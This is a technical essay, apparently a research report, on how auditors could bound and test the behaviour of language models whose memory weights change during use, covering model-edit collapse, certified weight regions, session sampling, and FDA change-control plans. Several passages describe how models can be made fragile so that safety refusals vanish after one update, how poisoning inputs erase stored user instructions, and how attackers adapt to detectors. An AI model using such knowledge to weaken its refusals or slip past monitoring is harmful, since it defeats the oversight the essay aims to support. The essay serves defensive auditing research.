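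A single edit can also ruin a model. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) reports such cases in all three models it tested. In the worst case, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters ended with a perplexity of 7,751, compared with 37 after a harmless edit. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) traces the problem, mainly in two GPT models, to the unusual way they represent the first token of a text and to the official code, which used two different kinds of key in the formula. Mismatched keys in the denominator can bring it close to zero, which can make the edit enormous. A cap on size could catch such an edit, although a cap on rank could not. An edit that successfully replaces one fact might pass both caps.

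Training even fewer numbers can improve a whole skill. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze all 7.6 billion weights of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained 13 new numbers. The method multiplies each number by a fixed random matrix and uses the sum to adjust weight matrices in all the layers, which share the same 13 numbers. Reinforcement learning, with a reward for each right answer, raised the model's score on grade-school math problems from 76 to 91 per cent. The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, which is less than a harmful instruction of 20 tokens may need.

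The gain depends on how one measures it. In a second set-up, the model already scored 88.2 per cent on the same problems before this training, and the 13 numbers added less than four points. Training them still raised its average over six math tests from 40.3 to 50.1 per cent, while training every weight raised it to 55.2. Larger models needed fewer numbers to get most of the benefit. Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics, and they suspect that the model already had the knowledge and had to learn only a style, such as writing longer answers. That explanation is sensible, but it wouldn't reassure an overseer, because harmful knowledge may also be in the slow weights already and need only a small change to bring it out.

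Behavior can also change because the memory loses something. A limit on size doesn't prevent this, since a memory full of zeros meets every such limit. If a user begins a session with "never delete files without asking", and only the memory holds that instruction, emptying the memory removes it. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) reports that some inputs make recurrent models lose earlier content, which can include such constraints.

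Capping the decay at each step gives only limited protection against forgetting. Kimi K3's cap leaves about 0.7 per cent of a channel after the strongest possible step and about 0.005 per cent after two. An auditor who cares about retention has to test for it separately. Operators can also keep important instructions where ordinary attention can reach them, so that the model doesn't depend on the memory alone.

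### A certified region of weights

Instead of following one change upward through the layers, an auditor can choose a property and look for a region of weights in which it always holds. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, do this for ordinary training updates. Their definition would suit an update rule just as well. Let θ be the model's weights, D′ a dataset, and u(θ, D′) the change that training on D′ makes. Let φ measure how badly the model does on an example (x, y), for instance 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The update mechanism is safe to the level δ if, for every possible D′,

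E[φ(θ + u(θ, D′), x, y)] ≤ δ

where E is the average over the examples the model will meet. An attacker may have written D′, and the limit still has to hold. The definition doesn't require the model to learn anything from D′, so a mechanism that never changes the weights is safe as long as the original model was good enough. The original model does have to be good enough, because D′ may be empty.

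To build a safe mechanism, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for what they call a locally invariant domain, a connected region that contains the original weights and in which every point meets the limit. Once the operator has such a region, if training produces weights outside it, the software moves them to the nearest point inside, a step called projection. The guarantee therefore holds for any data and any training algorithm.

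Suppose a model with two weights, f = w₂·w₁·x, has both weights equal to 1, and its output for x = 1 must stay between 0.5 and 1.5. If each weight may range from 0.78 to 1.22, the output stays between 0.61 and 1.49, so this square of weight values is a certified region. If a training update would set the weights to 0.6 and 1.5, projection changes them to 0.78 and 1.22, which give an output of 0.95. The unprojected weights would have given 0.9, which is also within the limits. The square excludes them because it limits each weight separately, even though a low value of one can offset a high value of the other.

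For real networks, the largest safe region is too hard to compute, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues mostly use boxes, with one interval for each weight. To check a box, the software calculates a lower and an upper bound on the score of each possible answer for each test example, using intervals in place of the weights as in Abstract Gradient Training. An example counts as correct only if the lower bound for the right answer is above the upper bounds for all the others. This takes at most four times as much computation as an ordinary run. To build a box, the software alternates between widening the intervals and penalizing any violation of the limit on behaviour, then checks the finished box again. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) applies the same interval calculation to the region that training could reach if someone altered a few of its examples. Before that calculation,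 the region provides only what the paper calls "a guarantee about weights".

The definition concerns an average over all the examples the model will meet, but the auditor has only a sample. A lucky sample could make a region look safer than it is. For a measure between 0 and 1 and a sample of N examples, the worst average over the region must therefore be no more than

δ − √(ln(1/β) / (2N))

where β is the accepted chance that the certificate is wrong. To certify an error rate of at most 10 per cent with 99 per cent confidence, the auditor needs a worst case of 5.2 per cent or less on 1,000 examples, or 8.5 per cent or less on 10,000. The examples should also have played no part in choosing the region.

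Ruling out rare failures takes far larger samples. To conclude with the same confidence that the model fails on fewer than one in a million examples, the auditor needs to test about 4.6 million and find no failures. The sample also has to resemble the questions the model will receive in use, and it won't if an attacker chooses those questions.

For a model with fast weights, the auditor would check whether the state bound keeps the fast weights inside the certified region. If it does, the property holds in every state the rule can reach. Otherwise, the designer can add the projection as the last step of each write. The outer loop would then have to train the slow weights with the projection in place, because the projection changes what the memory stores.

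The two regions are harder to compare because they usually have different shapes. A limit on the sum of the squared entries describes a ball, while the certificates describe a box. Suppose a memory has 128 by 128 entries and its size, the square root of that sum, is at most 10. The smallest box around the ball lets every entry range from −10 to 10, so the matrices at its corners have size 1,280. The auditor would have to certify memories up to 128 times as large as the limit allows.

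### How the certificates performed

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tested their method on Split-MNIST, which divides the ten handwritten digits into five pairs. A small network with two convolutional layers and one further layer learned the pairs in turn. Ordinary training on a new pair tends to make a network forget the earlier ones. To prevent this, the software calculated a region of weights for each pair that preserved accuracy on that pair, and later training had to stay inside the overlap of all the regions so far.

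Every method designed to prevent forgetting worked well when the network was given the pair each image came from. When it had to classify a digit as odd or even, or identify it among all the digits seen so far, accuracy fell as more pairs were added. On the identification task, the certified method was competitive with the uncertified ones and also guaranteed a minimum accuracy under any later training.

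A guarantee can leave little room for learning. In a shorter experiment with two pairs, the network's accuracy on the second pair was only 20 per cent. It rose to 73 per cent when the researchers used a small advance sample of the second pair to decide which weights to leave free, and froze the other 82.5 per cent. Without the advance sample, the best average was 39 per cent. A memory has to store whatever a user types, so its designers would have to guess from typical texts which weights to leave free.

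Making the box as large as possible didn't help either. The optimizer gained volume most easily by widening the intervals of weights that hardly affected the output, and it let the useful weights change very little. Boxes from early in the optimization left more room for learning the next task than the larger, later ones.

On Split-CIFAR10, a similar test with photographs of animals and vehicles, the researchers trained a larger network, ResNet18, on the first pair of classes and then changed only its last layer. The method was consistently better than the alternatives at telling animals from vehicles, although its guaranteed accuracy was lower than the accuracy the uncertified methods achieved. Naming the exact class remained very hard for every method.

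The language tests used five existing language models to turn each text into a vector. The researchers trained one linear layer to recognize hate speech from these vectors, certified a region for that layer, and then retrained it on five other collections of hate speech. The certificates often guaranteed that the layer would keep a substantial part of its original accuracy. Accuracy on the new collections sometimes fell slightly, and in other cases matched or beat an uncertified comparison. Experiments on judging the sentiment of reviews in several languages gave similar results. The language models stayed fixed throughout, and only the final linear layer changed.

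That is the easiest case, because the bounds get looser with depth. Part of the problem is that the same change to each weight can move a deeper model's output further. In the two-weight model, each weight can move by 0.22 before the output might leave the range from 0.5 to 1.5. If the model had 20 weights in a row, all equal to 1, each could move by only 0.02.

The interval method makes the limits narrower still, because here too it does not track which values depend on one another. Suppose one neuron's output lies between 0.9 and 1.1, two later neurons both copy it, and a fourth subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0, but the software calculates a range from −0.2 to 0.2 because it treats the two copies as if they could vary independently. Each further layer can add errors of this kind and amplify the earlier ones.

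Weights in early layers are restricted most, because their intervals pass through every later layer. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that the early layers of a deep network may end up practically frozen while the last ones stay fairly free. They also report that an earlier interval method needed learning rates from 1,000 down to 10⁻²⁰ in its published experiments. In models like Kimi K3, the memories are spread through most of the layers, so many of the fast weights would be in layers where a certificate allows almost no change.

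The certificate covers only a chosen, measurable property, which in these experiments was accuracy on a task. An auditor could instead measure what share of a list of harmful requests the model refuses. A model could meet a limit on that share and still give dangerous advice about something that isn't on the list. Longer answers would be harder to certify than single classifications, because each token the model writes becomes part of its next input.

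### Why the starting weights belong in the audit

A certified region depends on the weights it surrounds, and two models that behave identically can have very different weights. In f = w₂·w₁·x, the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both return x unchanged. Now train each model for one step on the input 1 with a target of 2, using half the squared error and a learning rate of 0.1. Both models return 1, so both have an error of −1, and the step adds a tenth of each weight to the other one:

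| Weights before | Output before | Weights after one step | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | (1.1, 1.1) | 1.21 |
| (10, 0.1) | 1 | (10.01, 1.1) | 11.01 |

Querying the models beforehand could not have predicted this difference, but the certified regions show it. The output for x = 1 stays between 0.5 and 1.5 if each weight moves by no more than about 0.22 from (1, 1), or 0.049 from (10, 0.1). Projection would leave the step from (1, 1) unchanged and shorten the step from (10, 0.1) so that the output is 1.49.

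A memory with two layers can have the same imbalance in its starting state, so an auditor who studies only the update rule could miss it. A single-matrix memory can't have a hidden imbalance of this kind, because two matrices that return the same output for every key are the same matrix, and the rule will update them in the same way.

Bakman and colleagues proved their theorem about questioning for full networks and any choice of forbidden answers, under mild conditions. They count a model as robust if it gives none of the forbidden answers after one gradient step of any size on the chosen data. They also proved that the number of forbidden answers a model can conceal has no upper limit and can grow in proportion to its number of hidden parameters.

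They compared an ordinary version of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 with one deliberately made fragile. The table shows the results in per cent.

| Test | Version | Before | After one step on general instructions | After one step on math problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to harmful requests | Ordinary | 97.5 | 97.3 | 97.5 |
| | Fragile | 95.4 | 8.5 | 92.3 |
| Correct answers to trivia questions | Ordinary | 58.8 | 58.2 | 57.8 |
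| | Fragile | 54.9 | 6.2 | 54.9 |
| Score on private facts it should withhold | Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Fragile | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Before the step, the two versions look much the same. Bakman and colleagues don't claim that such fragility commonly arises in ordinary training, but they think less extreme forms may, for instance after several harmless updates.

There is already evidence of gradual damage. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) and *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) both cite studies in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safety behaviour. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) explains this by suggesting that safety behaviour seems to depend on a small number of directions in weight space, and that training on an unrelated task starts out almost perpendicular to them. The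 paper proves that, under certain geometric conditions, continued training still damages safety, so an auditor who checked only the direction of the first step would miss the problem.

Those studies concern fine-tuning, where the changes last. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) found in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* that temporary adaptation to a plainly worded harmful request can also weaken refusals, though it had little effect on the largest models they tested. Their experiments updated a model's ordinary weights. The fast weights in Titans or Kimi K3 are separate from those weights, and the outer loop has trained the rest of the network to work with them as they change. The damage may well be smaller there, but that needs testing.

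### Checking the weights and testing after updates

An auditor with access to the weights can measure how strongly a model will react to an update. In the two-weight example, a small step on x = 1 changes the output for the same input by roughly the learning rate times the size of the error times (w₁² + w₂²). The last factor is 2 for the weights (1, 1) and about 100 for (10, 0.1). For a large network, software can calculate the corresponding number from two gradients, one for the update text and one for a test question. This measurement is a good way to find fragile models, but it covers only the texts and questions the auditor chose, and it becomes unreliable for large steps.

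Other checks look for traces of particular changes. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) identifies which layer someone edited from the fact that a ROME edit has rank one, and what kind of fact the edit concerned from the altered matrix. That could help an operator who suspects tampering with the slow weights, but it would help little with the fast weights of a matrix memory, because every normal write there also has rank one.

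Testing the model after simulated updates is more direct. The auditor runs the update rule on a variety of texts and then gives the model the usual safety tests. The choice of texts matters a lot. An auditor who had simulated only a step on math problems for the fragile Llama model would have seen its safety score fall by about three points and would probably have approved it, even though it failed almost completely after a step on general instructions. The size of the step matters too, so the tests should include the strongest writes that the gates allow.

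Service providers can run a similar check during use. Antonelli and colleagues propose that a provider keep a private set of harmful texts, compare the probability the model assigns to them before and after it adapts to a request, and flag the request if that probability rises sharply. This caught the attacks in their own experiments with few false alarms, but they doubt that it would stop attackers who knew about the check and adjusted their methods. Testing every adaptation is practical for a model that adapts once per request, but a model that updates its weights at every token would have to be tested at selected moments instead.

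Some methods restrain the update itself. SafeLoRA, which *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs* examines, takes a finished fine-tuning update and replaces it with its projection onto a set of safety-related directions if the two differ too much. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, estimate the risk continuously during fine-tuning and constrain the updates accordingly. In models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, this preserved safety behavior while the models still learned their tasks. Neither method proves that the property holds in every state. A projection onto directions that seem safe is very different from a projection onto a region where someone has proved a limit.

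The outer loop may be the best place to address the problem, because it already trains the slow weights through the updates they produce. During training, developers could run the model on a long text so that its memory updates, test whether it still refuses what it should, and penalize any failure in the loss. The slow weights would then learn to produce updates that leave refusals intact. Researchers have similarly trained models to resist harmful fine-tuning, but Bakman and colleagues report that later work broke these defenses with attacks designed for them. The same could happen here, since training can include only a sample of the texts that users might write.

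Developers could also train on a calculated worst case. The interval calculation is differentiable, so the outer loop could in principle adjust the slow weights until the certified region was large enough to contain every reachable memory. The intervals would probably be too loose for this to be practical in a deep language model today, but it might work for a small memory near the output.

### Guarantees about average error

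Some mathematical guarantees for test-time training concern average performance. *A Decision-Theoretic View of Test-Time Training* (Wakayama, 2026) studies models that take a few gradient steps on the solved examples in a prompt before they answer a new question. A model learns too little from the examples if it takes too few steps, and also learns the errors in the examples if it takes too many. Wakayama's method chooses the number of steps for each prompt by finding which number best explains the model's errors on the examples.

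The theorem limits how far this choice can mislead. It belongs to a family of results known as PAC-Bayes guarantees, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Suppose the prompt contains n examples and the method chooses among K possible numbers of steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected score of the chosen number on fresh errors of the same kind is worse than its score on the prompt by at most

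√(v(ln K + ln(1/δ)) / n)

Here δ is the accepted chance of failure, and v depends on how well the method's assumptions about the errors match reality and equals 1 when they match perfectly. For v = 1, K = 20 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.77 with 10 examples and 0.077 with 1,000. The score is a negative log-probability per example, so 0.77 is a wide margin.

In an experiment with a small language model and 2,000 tasks, the squared error was 0.0747 without adaptation, 0.0734 with eight adaptation steps on every prompt, and 0.0719 when the method chose the number of steps for each prompt. The improvement is small but statistically clear, and the method took fewer steps on prompts with many wrong examples. An overseer might welcome this because it limits how much a model learns from unreliable text.

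However, the theorem can't replace a behavior bound. It assumes that the model responds almost linearly to small updates and that its errors follow a Gaussian distribution. It limits how well the chosen number of steps fits the examples in the prompt, which Wakayama says doesn't guarantee the best answer to the new question. With δ at 0.05, the limit may also fail for one prompt in 20, and an attacker would look for those prompts. The definition of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also contains an average, but only over the test examples, and it allows no exceptions among the updates.

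### Certifying one answer at a time

If no useful limit holds for every reachable state, the software can still try to prove a limit for each answer before the user sees it. Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez do this in a graph network, where they freeze the weights and let a learned component adjust the network's internal vectors. The software then uses local amplification factors to compare the adjusted network with the original. It releases the new prediction only if it can prove that no possible answer has lost more than a set fraction of its original probability. Otherwise it returns the original prediction.

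For example, if the permitted factor is e^−0.1, an answer that had a probability of 90 per cent must keep at least 81 per cent. The proof doesn't require the adjustment to be good or the right answer to be known. On a large network of scientific papers, the method took 1.42 times as long as running the original network once, and it improved the predictions slightly.

A fast-weight memory also acts by changing vectors inside a network, so the approach could carry over in principle, but it is hard to choose what to use as the original. A language model with an empty memory lacks information from the earlier text, and the memory is meant to change the model's answers. A rule that kept every probability close to its empty-memory value would make the memory useless.

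An overseer could instead protect only certain behavior. For instance, the software could require that reading a document never reduce the probability of refusing a harmful request below a set fraction of what it would be with an empty memory. The model could still use the document for everything else. But enforcing this limit would require a test for harmful requests, a way to calculate the probability of a refusal that may take many forms, and amplification factors that stay small through dozens of layers. The experiments with graph networks don't show whether any of this is feasible in a large language model.

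## Sampling the weight states that the limits leave uncertain

Unless an auditor has a bound on a large language model's behavior in every state its update rule can reach, the auditor still has to test some of those states. The limits on the memory's size also depend on assumptions about the running software, which someone has to check.

Inspection during use therefore includes both checking the assumptions and testing behavior. Software can check the assumptions in every session because the check needs only a few numbers. Testing behavior requires running a long list of questions on each weight state, so an auditor can test only a small share of states.

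### Checking the assumptions while the model runs

The size limits are guaranteed only if the slow weights are the ones the auditor examined, each session starts from an approved state, the decay gate never falls below its minimum, and the software clips every gradient that needs it.

The first two are easy to check with a hash, a short code computed from a file that almost certainly changes if any bit of the file changes. The software compares the hash of the slow weights with the hash of the audited release, and does the same for the fast weights at the start of each session. The second comparison would catch a missed reset, or a programming error that gave one user another user's memory, which can happen because a server holds many users' memories at once.

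For the gates and the clipping, the software can record the smallest decay and the largest clipped gradient in each session. It should record them after rounding, because rounding can remove a minimum decay that the design guarantees.

The memory's size is also worth recording, because an alarm on size would have caught the training run of Zhang and colleagues in which an entry reached 3 × 10³⁶ while the loss looked normal. But a size alarm can't replace the check on the gates. If the decay gate gets stuck at zero and the size limit is 10, the attack with perpendicular keys would take 10,000 writes to exceed the limit, using the earlier numbers, and ordinary text might never exceed it.

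Software can also repeat a sample of writes in higher precision and compare the results. This takes little storage because, as *DeltaLog* (2026) explains, a token's update consists of vectors much smaller than the matrix they change. For a memory of 128 by 128 entries, two vectors hold 256 numbers and the matrix holds 16,384, so a log of 64 writes takes about as much space as one copy of the memory. Programming errors tend to affect many writes, so checking a small sample will usually reveal them.

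### What a clean sample shows

The questions used to test a state's behavior change the fast weights, so the auditor has to run each question on a fresh copy of the original state. Young had to do this with Qwen3.5, which overwrites its memory in place. In a model that also uses attention, the copy has to include the stored keys and values.

Suppose an auditor picks 3,000 of 10 million sessions at random, tests one state from each, and finds no failures. If a share p of all sessions would fail the test, the chance of this clean result is

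(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

which drops to 5 per cent when p is about 0.1 per cent. The auditor can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the share is no higher than that. But 0.1 per cent of 10 million is 10,000, so the clean sample still allows 10,000 failing sessions. (A handy approximation for the upper limit is 3 divided by the sample size.) Medicine has the same problem with rare complications. Hanley and Lippman-Hand stressed in 1983 that seeing no events doesn't justify concluding that the risk is zero, according to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026).

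Stronger conclusions soon become unaffordable:

| Failing sessions to rule out, among 10 million | Random sessions to test, all without failure |
|---|---|
| 10,000 or more | 3,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 30,000 |
| 100 or more | 295,000 |
| 10 or more | 2.6 million |
| Any at all | 9.5 million |

Ordinary safety tests have too few prompts to go beyond the first row of the table. The largest of the eight test suites in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) has 2,100 prompts, so a perfect score can't rule out a failure rate of up to 0.14 per cent. On a suite of 313 prompts, a model that fails on one prompt in a thousand would get a perfect score 73 per cent of the time.

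States from one session resemble each other, so 3,000 states from 100 long sessions give much less information than 3,000 states from separate sessions. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) deals with a similar problem by counting six paraphrases of each question as one in the statistics.

The test may also miss a bad state. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 82 per cent of prompt-model combinations showed no failure in three attempts, and a few combinations produced most of the failures. If a question produces a dangerous answer once in 100 attempts, three attempts will miss it 97 per cent of the time. A test that catches half of the bad states doubles the upper limit, from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent.

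Measuring the probability of failure gives more information per test than counting failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) calculate how likely each prompt is to produce a forbidden output, even if it didn't produce one in the test. They then extrapolate from the ten riskiest prompts.

Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 prompts have a probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. The method assumes that it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in scale, to −2.7, −1.8 and −1.2, so the riskiest prompt in a million would have a probability of about 6.5 per cent. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast misuse at 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. An auditor could sample weight states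 instead of prompts and forecast in the same way, though the experiments covered only models with fixed weights.

### Attackers and later changes

All these calculations assume that future sessions will resemble the sampled ones. Suppose 100 of the 10 million sessions belong to attackers whose texts always work. A random sample of 3,000 has a 97 per cent chance of including none of them. The auditor's conclusion is still correct, because 100 in 10 million is far below 0.1 per cent. But if one of those texts spreads online, 50,000 people may paste it into the model the next day, and the old sample provides no evidence about those sessions.

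Such texts can be rare in ordinary use but easy to repeat, like the short phrases that Le Mercier and colleagues used to make Mamba models forget. The forecasts of Jones and colleagues share the weakness of the simpler calculation, since they assume that attackers don't adapt to the model.

States can also change after the test. An auditor who tests a memory at token 100,000 has tested only that state, and the session may go on to a million tokens.

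### Choosing which states to test

Random sampling rarely finds rare failures, so an auditor might search for suspicious states instead. The table compares random sampling with three ways of searching.

| Method | What it finds best | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Common failures, with an estimate of how common they are | Rare failures and new attacks |
| Distance from the starting weights | Many writes that push in the same direction | Small changes with large effects |
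| Unusual gate activity | Sudden erasure or very strong writes | Slow drift made of ordinary writes |
| Changed answers on a private test set | Changes in the behavior that the questions cover | Everything else, and drift too small to measure |

Slow drift is hard to detect because no single write looks odd. Ten thousand writes of size 0.001 move a memory without decay by 10 if they all point the same way, but by only about 0.1 if their directions are random. The gate log could look the same in both cases. Measuring distance from the starting weights, rather than from the previous state, would reveal the difference.

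Distance is an imperfect guide to harm, however. In *CANARY*, Parekh (2026) tried to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones by how much fine-tuning had changed the model's internal vectors. The raw size of the change scored 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Filtering out changes of style first raised the score to 0.96. Distances between weights may be even less informative than distances between internal vectors, because a small edit in the right place can replace a fact.

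Gate activity is most useful for spotting erasure. In the Mamba formula that Yarden and colleagues give, with a decay constant of −1, a gate value of 0.01 keeps 99 per cent of the old contents and a value of 5 keeps 0.7 per cent. A burst of high values therefore marks a place where the model may have lost an instruction, though a harmless change of subject could produce the same burst.

A private test set measures an update's effects directly, whatever caused them. Antonelli and colleagues' detector for test-time training measures how much more likely an update makes the answers to 100 harmful questions. In four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, it caught every attack and raised false alarms on at most 2 per cent of harmless requests. But they tested each model on only about 50 harmless requests, so even zero false alarms would be consistent with a true rate of almost 6 per cent. At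 a 2 per cent rate, 10 million sessions would produce 200,000 false alarms. If 1,000 of those sessions were really bad, only about one in 200 flagged sessions would be bad.

*RADE* (2026) proposes a simpler measure, the share of requests on which two consecutive versions choose different outcomes, such as answering or declining. It recommends using both a permanent set of questions and a fresh one. The measure shows which requests need a closer look, but it misses cases where a correct answer becomes a dangerous one, because both count as answering.

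Kaplan measured how small a change in behavior such tests can detect. With 30 questions about self-interested behavior, the smallest reliably detectable change was about 3 percentage points for a model that nearly always answered well, and up to 11 for a less consistent one. Halving the detectable change takes four times as many questions, so detecting a 1-point change in the less consistent model would take about 3,500. If that model's behavior drifted by 1 point a week, comparing each week with the last using 30 questions would probably never show the drift, but comparing with the starting state would show it after about 11 weeks.

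A model's reasoning can also hide a change. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers about self-interest were indistinguishable from those of a version trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, the same weights gave the good answer 30 percentage points less often.

Another of Kaplan's experiments comes closer to testing fast weights. It put 100 exchanges of medical advice into the conversation before each question, without training the model. In a Qwen3.5 model, this changes the fast weights as well as the stored context. With reasoning on, even entirely harmful advice caused little or no drift. The test could have detected a change of 2.5 points on self-interest, but it could have missed a change of up to 11 points on harmful requests.

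A model's internal vectors may give an earlier warning than its answers do. Parekh detected harmful fine-tuning when 1 per cent of the data was harmful, whereas the outputs showed no sign of it below 7.5 per cent. The method needs only 10 to 30 prompts and no generated text, and Parekh tested it on fine-tuned models of up to 2 billion parameters. In a fast-weight model, every document changes the internal vectors, so an auditor would first have to learn how they vary in ordinary sessions.

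A sensible auditor would combine these methods, for instance by drawing half of the states at random and the other half from flagged sessions. The auditor can estimate how many sessions fail only from the random half.

### Reading the memory directly

A recurrent state has no separate entry for each token, as *Just Let Linear States Forget the Distant Past* (2026) points out, so we can't read the individual writes from a memory, although that would be better. If a one-number memory holds 7, the writes may have been 3 and 4, or 5 and 2.

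Asking the model what it has stored is unreliable too. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) tested a small Titans model with 10, 25 and 50 facts. The model learned all of them in training, but it recalled only 0 to 40 per cent when it had to produce the answer itself, and got 45 to 85 per cent right in multiple choice. A model's failure to repeat a planted instruction is therefore weak evidence that the instruction is gone. The memory's size isn't a reliable guide to how much the model can recall either. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) found that the number of stored pairs a model can retrieve grows roughly in proportion to the size of its state if it trains directly on that task, but ordinary language-model training doesn't reliably develop the ability.

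Researchers have also trained probes, small classifiers that try to read a property from a model's internal numbers. In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) trained probes on the final states of a Mamba model with 130 million parameters. States for unrelated sentences pointed in almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9999, where 1 means identical directions. A probe for grammatical correctness put all 1,043 test sentences in the same class. Yet a probe for positive or negative sentiment was right 79 per cent of the time, so the tiny differences between states carried information.

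Probes on the layer's outputs did better on both tasks. Wagh and Singh conclude that the path from the memory to the output recovers information that is hard to read from the raw state. That may be right, but they averaged each state over 16 dimensions before probing it, which could have destroyed some of the information.

Young's dictionary of writes is more promising. It also worked on a Mamba-2 model with 370 million parameters, where replacing a write with the closest pattern worked better than deleting it in 88 per cent of cases. But when Young trained the dictionary again from a different random start, fewer than 1 per cent of the patterns reappeared, so two auditors could describe the same memory in different terms. At 4 billion parameters, where the replacement test had failed, strengthening patterns linked to sentence endings still cut line breaks by a third, but a similar attempt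 with proper nouns had no effect.

None of these methods can produce a reliable list of what a deployed model's memory contains. If the operator has kept the text, reading it is still the best way to find out.

### Memories that reset, persist or serve many users

What a sample is worth depends on how long a memory lasts and how many people use it.

| Memory | States at risk | Who is affected by a bad state | Best use of 3,000 tests |
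|---|---|---|---|
| Reset after each session | Those of 10 million separate sessions | One user, for one session | One state from each of 3,000 random sessions |
| Kept for each user | One million memories that keep changing | One user, in every later session | A new random sample at regular intervals |
| Shared by everyone | One memory that keeps changing | Every user | 3,000 questions to each new version |

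If the memory resets, the tested session will often have ended before the auditor has the results. The test can't help that user, but it provides evidence about the rule and how people use the model. This evidence stays useful as long as neither changes much.

If each user's memory persists, failures can accumulate. Suppose 0.1 per cent of a million healthy memories go bad each month and nobody repairs them. After a year about 12,000 are bad, and a clean sample from the first month would not reveal this. But persistence also makes finding a bad memory directly useful, because the operator can restore an earlier copy before the user returns.

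A size limit that relies on a minimum decay still holds when memory persists across any number of sessions, but one that relies on session length has to count the tokens of all sessions together. For the undecayed memory in the earlier calculation, the limit rises from 229 after one session of a million tokens to about 2,290 after 100 such sessions.

If all users share one memory, one attacker could affect everyone, but the operator has only one state to test. The operator can collect new writes in a copy, keep the live memory frozen, and release the copy only after it passes the tests. Hourly releases would produce 8,760 versions a year, few enough for software to test every one.

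Even in models that reset, thousands of sessions may start from the same fast weights, saved from a stored opening passage. The operator can also test that state thoroughly once, before anyone uses it.

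## How medicine and flight control approve a rule for change

Medicine and aviation both have experience with systems that change after approval. American regulators let medical device makers get a plan of changes approved in advance. Aerospace engineers have worked since the 1950s on controllers that adjust themselves in flight, and their proofs resemble the ones an auditor of an update rule would need. Approving the procedure for change has not removed the need to check the resulting system in either field.

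### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, 2026). A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness generally requires a new application. To spare manufacturers an application for every retraining, FDA proposed predetermined change control plans in 2019, and Congress wrote them into law in 2022. FDA finalized its guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024, and the current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

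A manufacturer who wants a plan submits it with the device. If FDA authorizes both, the manufacturer can later make the listed changes without applying again.

A plan has three parts. In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, software monitors intensive care patients and sounds an alarm when one becomes unstable, and the manufacturer wants to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. In the first part of the plan, the description of modifications, the manufacturer specifies the change and the performance it should produce. The retrained model must give significantly fewer false alarms, while the share of real emergencies it detects stays within a set margin of the original. The manufacturer also specifies whether software will make the change automatically, whether every device will get the same change, and how often updates will come.

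The second part, the modification protocol, sets out how the manufacturer will collect data and retrain, test and release the model, with the pass marks fixed in advance. The manufacturer uses the third part, the impact assessment, to weigh the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

The permission is narrow. If the retrained software turns out to predict emergencies before they begin, the manufacturer needs a new application to offer this as a feature, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. In another FDA example, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as the plan allows, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. That also requires a new application. Selling a device that departs from its plan is generally illegal.

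The FDA recommends that a plan contain only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. No plan could list every weight state of a Titans memory. For automatic updates, however, the FDA suggests defining their range with "boundaries or guardrails", and a state bound would be one such boundary.

### Every new version still has to pass its tests

Under an authorized plan, FDA doesn't review each new version, but the manufacturer still has to validate each one. In the December 2024 text, FDA asks the manufacturer to test the entire device after each change, not only the part that changed. If a version fails and the manufacturer can't trace the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan, it must record the failure and must not release the change.

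The FDA also wants the manufacturer to compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. Comparing with the original catches a decline too slow to show up between consecutive versions, as it does with a drifting memory.

*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) describes software that uses such a comparison to decide whether to release an update. The researchers tested it on a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The original model detected 72.3 per cent of cases. A version retrained on data that the researchers had contaminated with records from another hospital detected 70.2 per cent. That was above the fixed minimum of 66 per cent, but the drop from the original exceeded the permitted 1.5 points, so the software referred the retrained version to clinicians.

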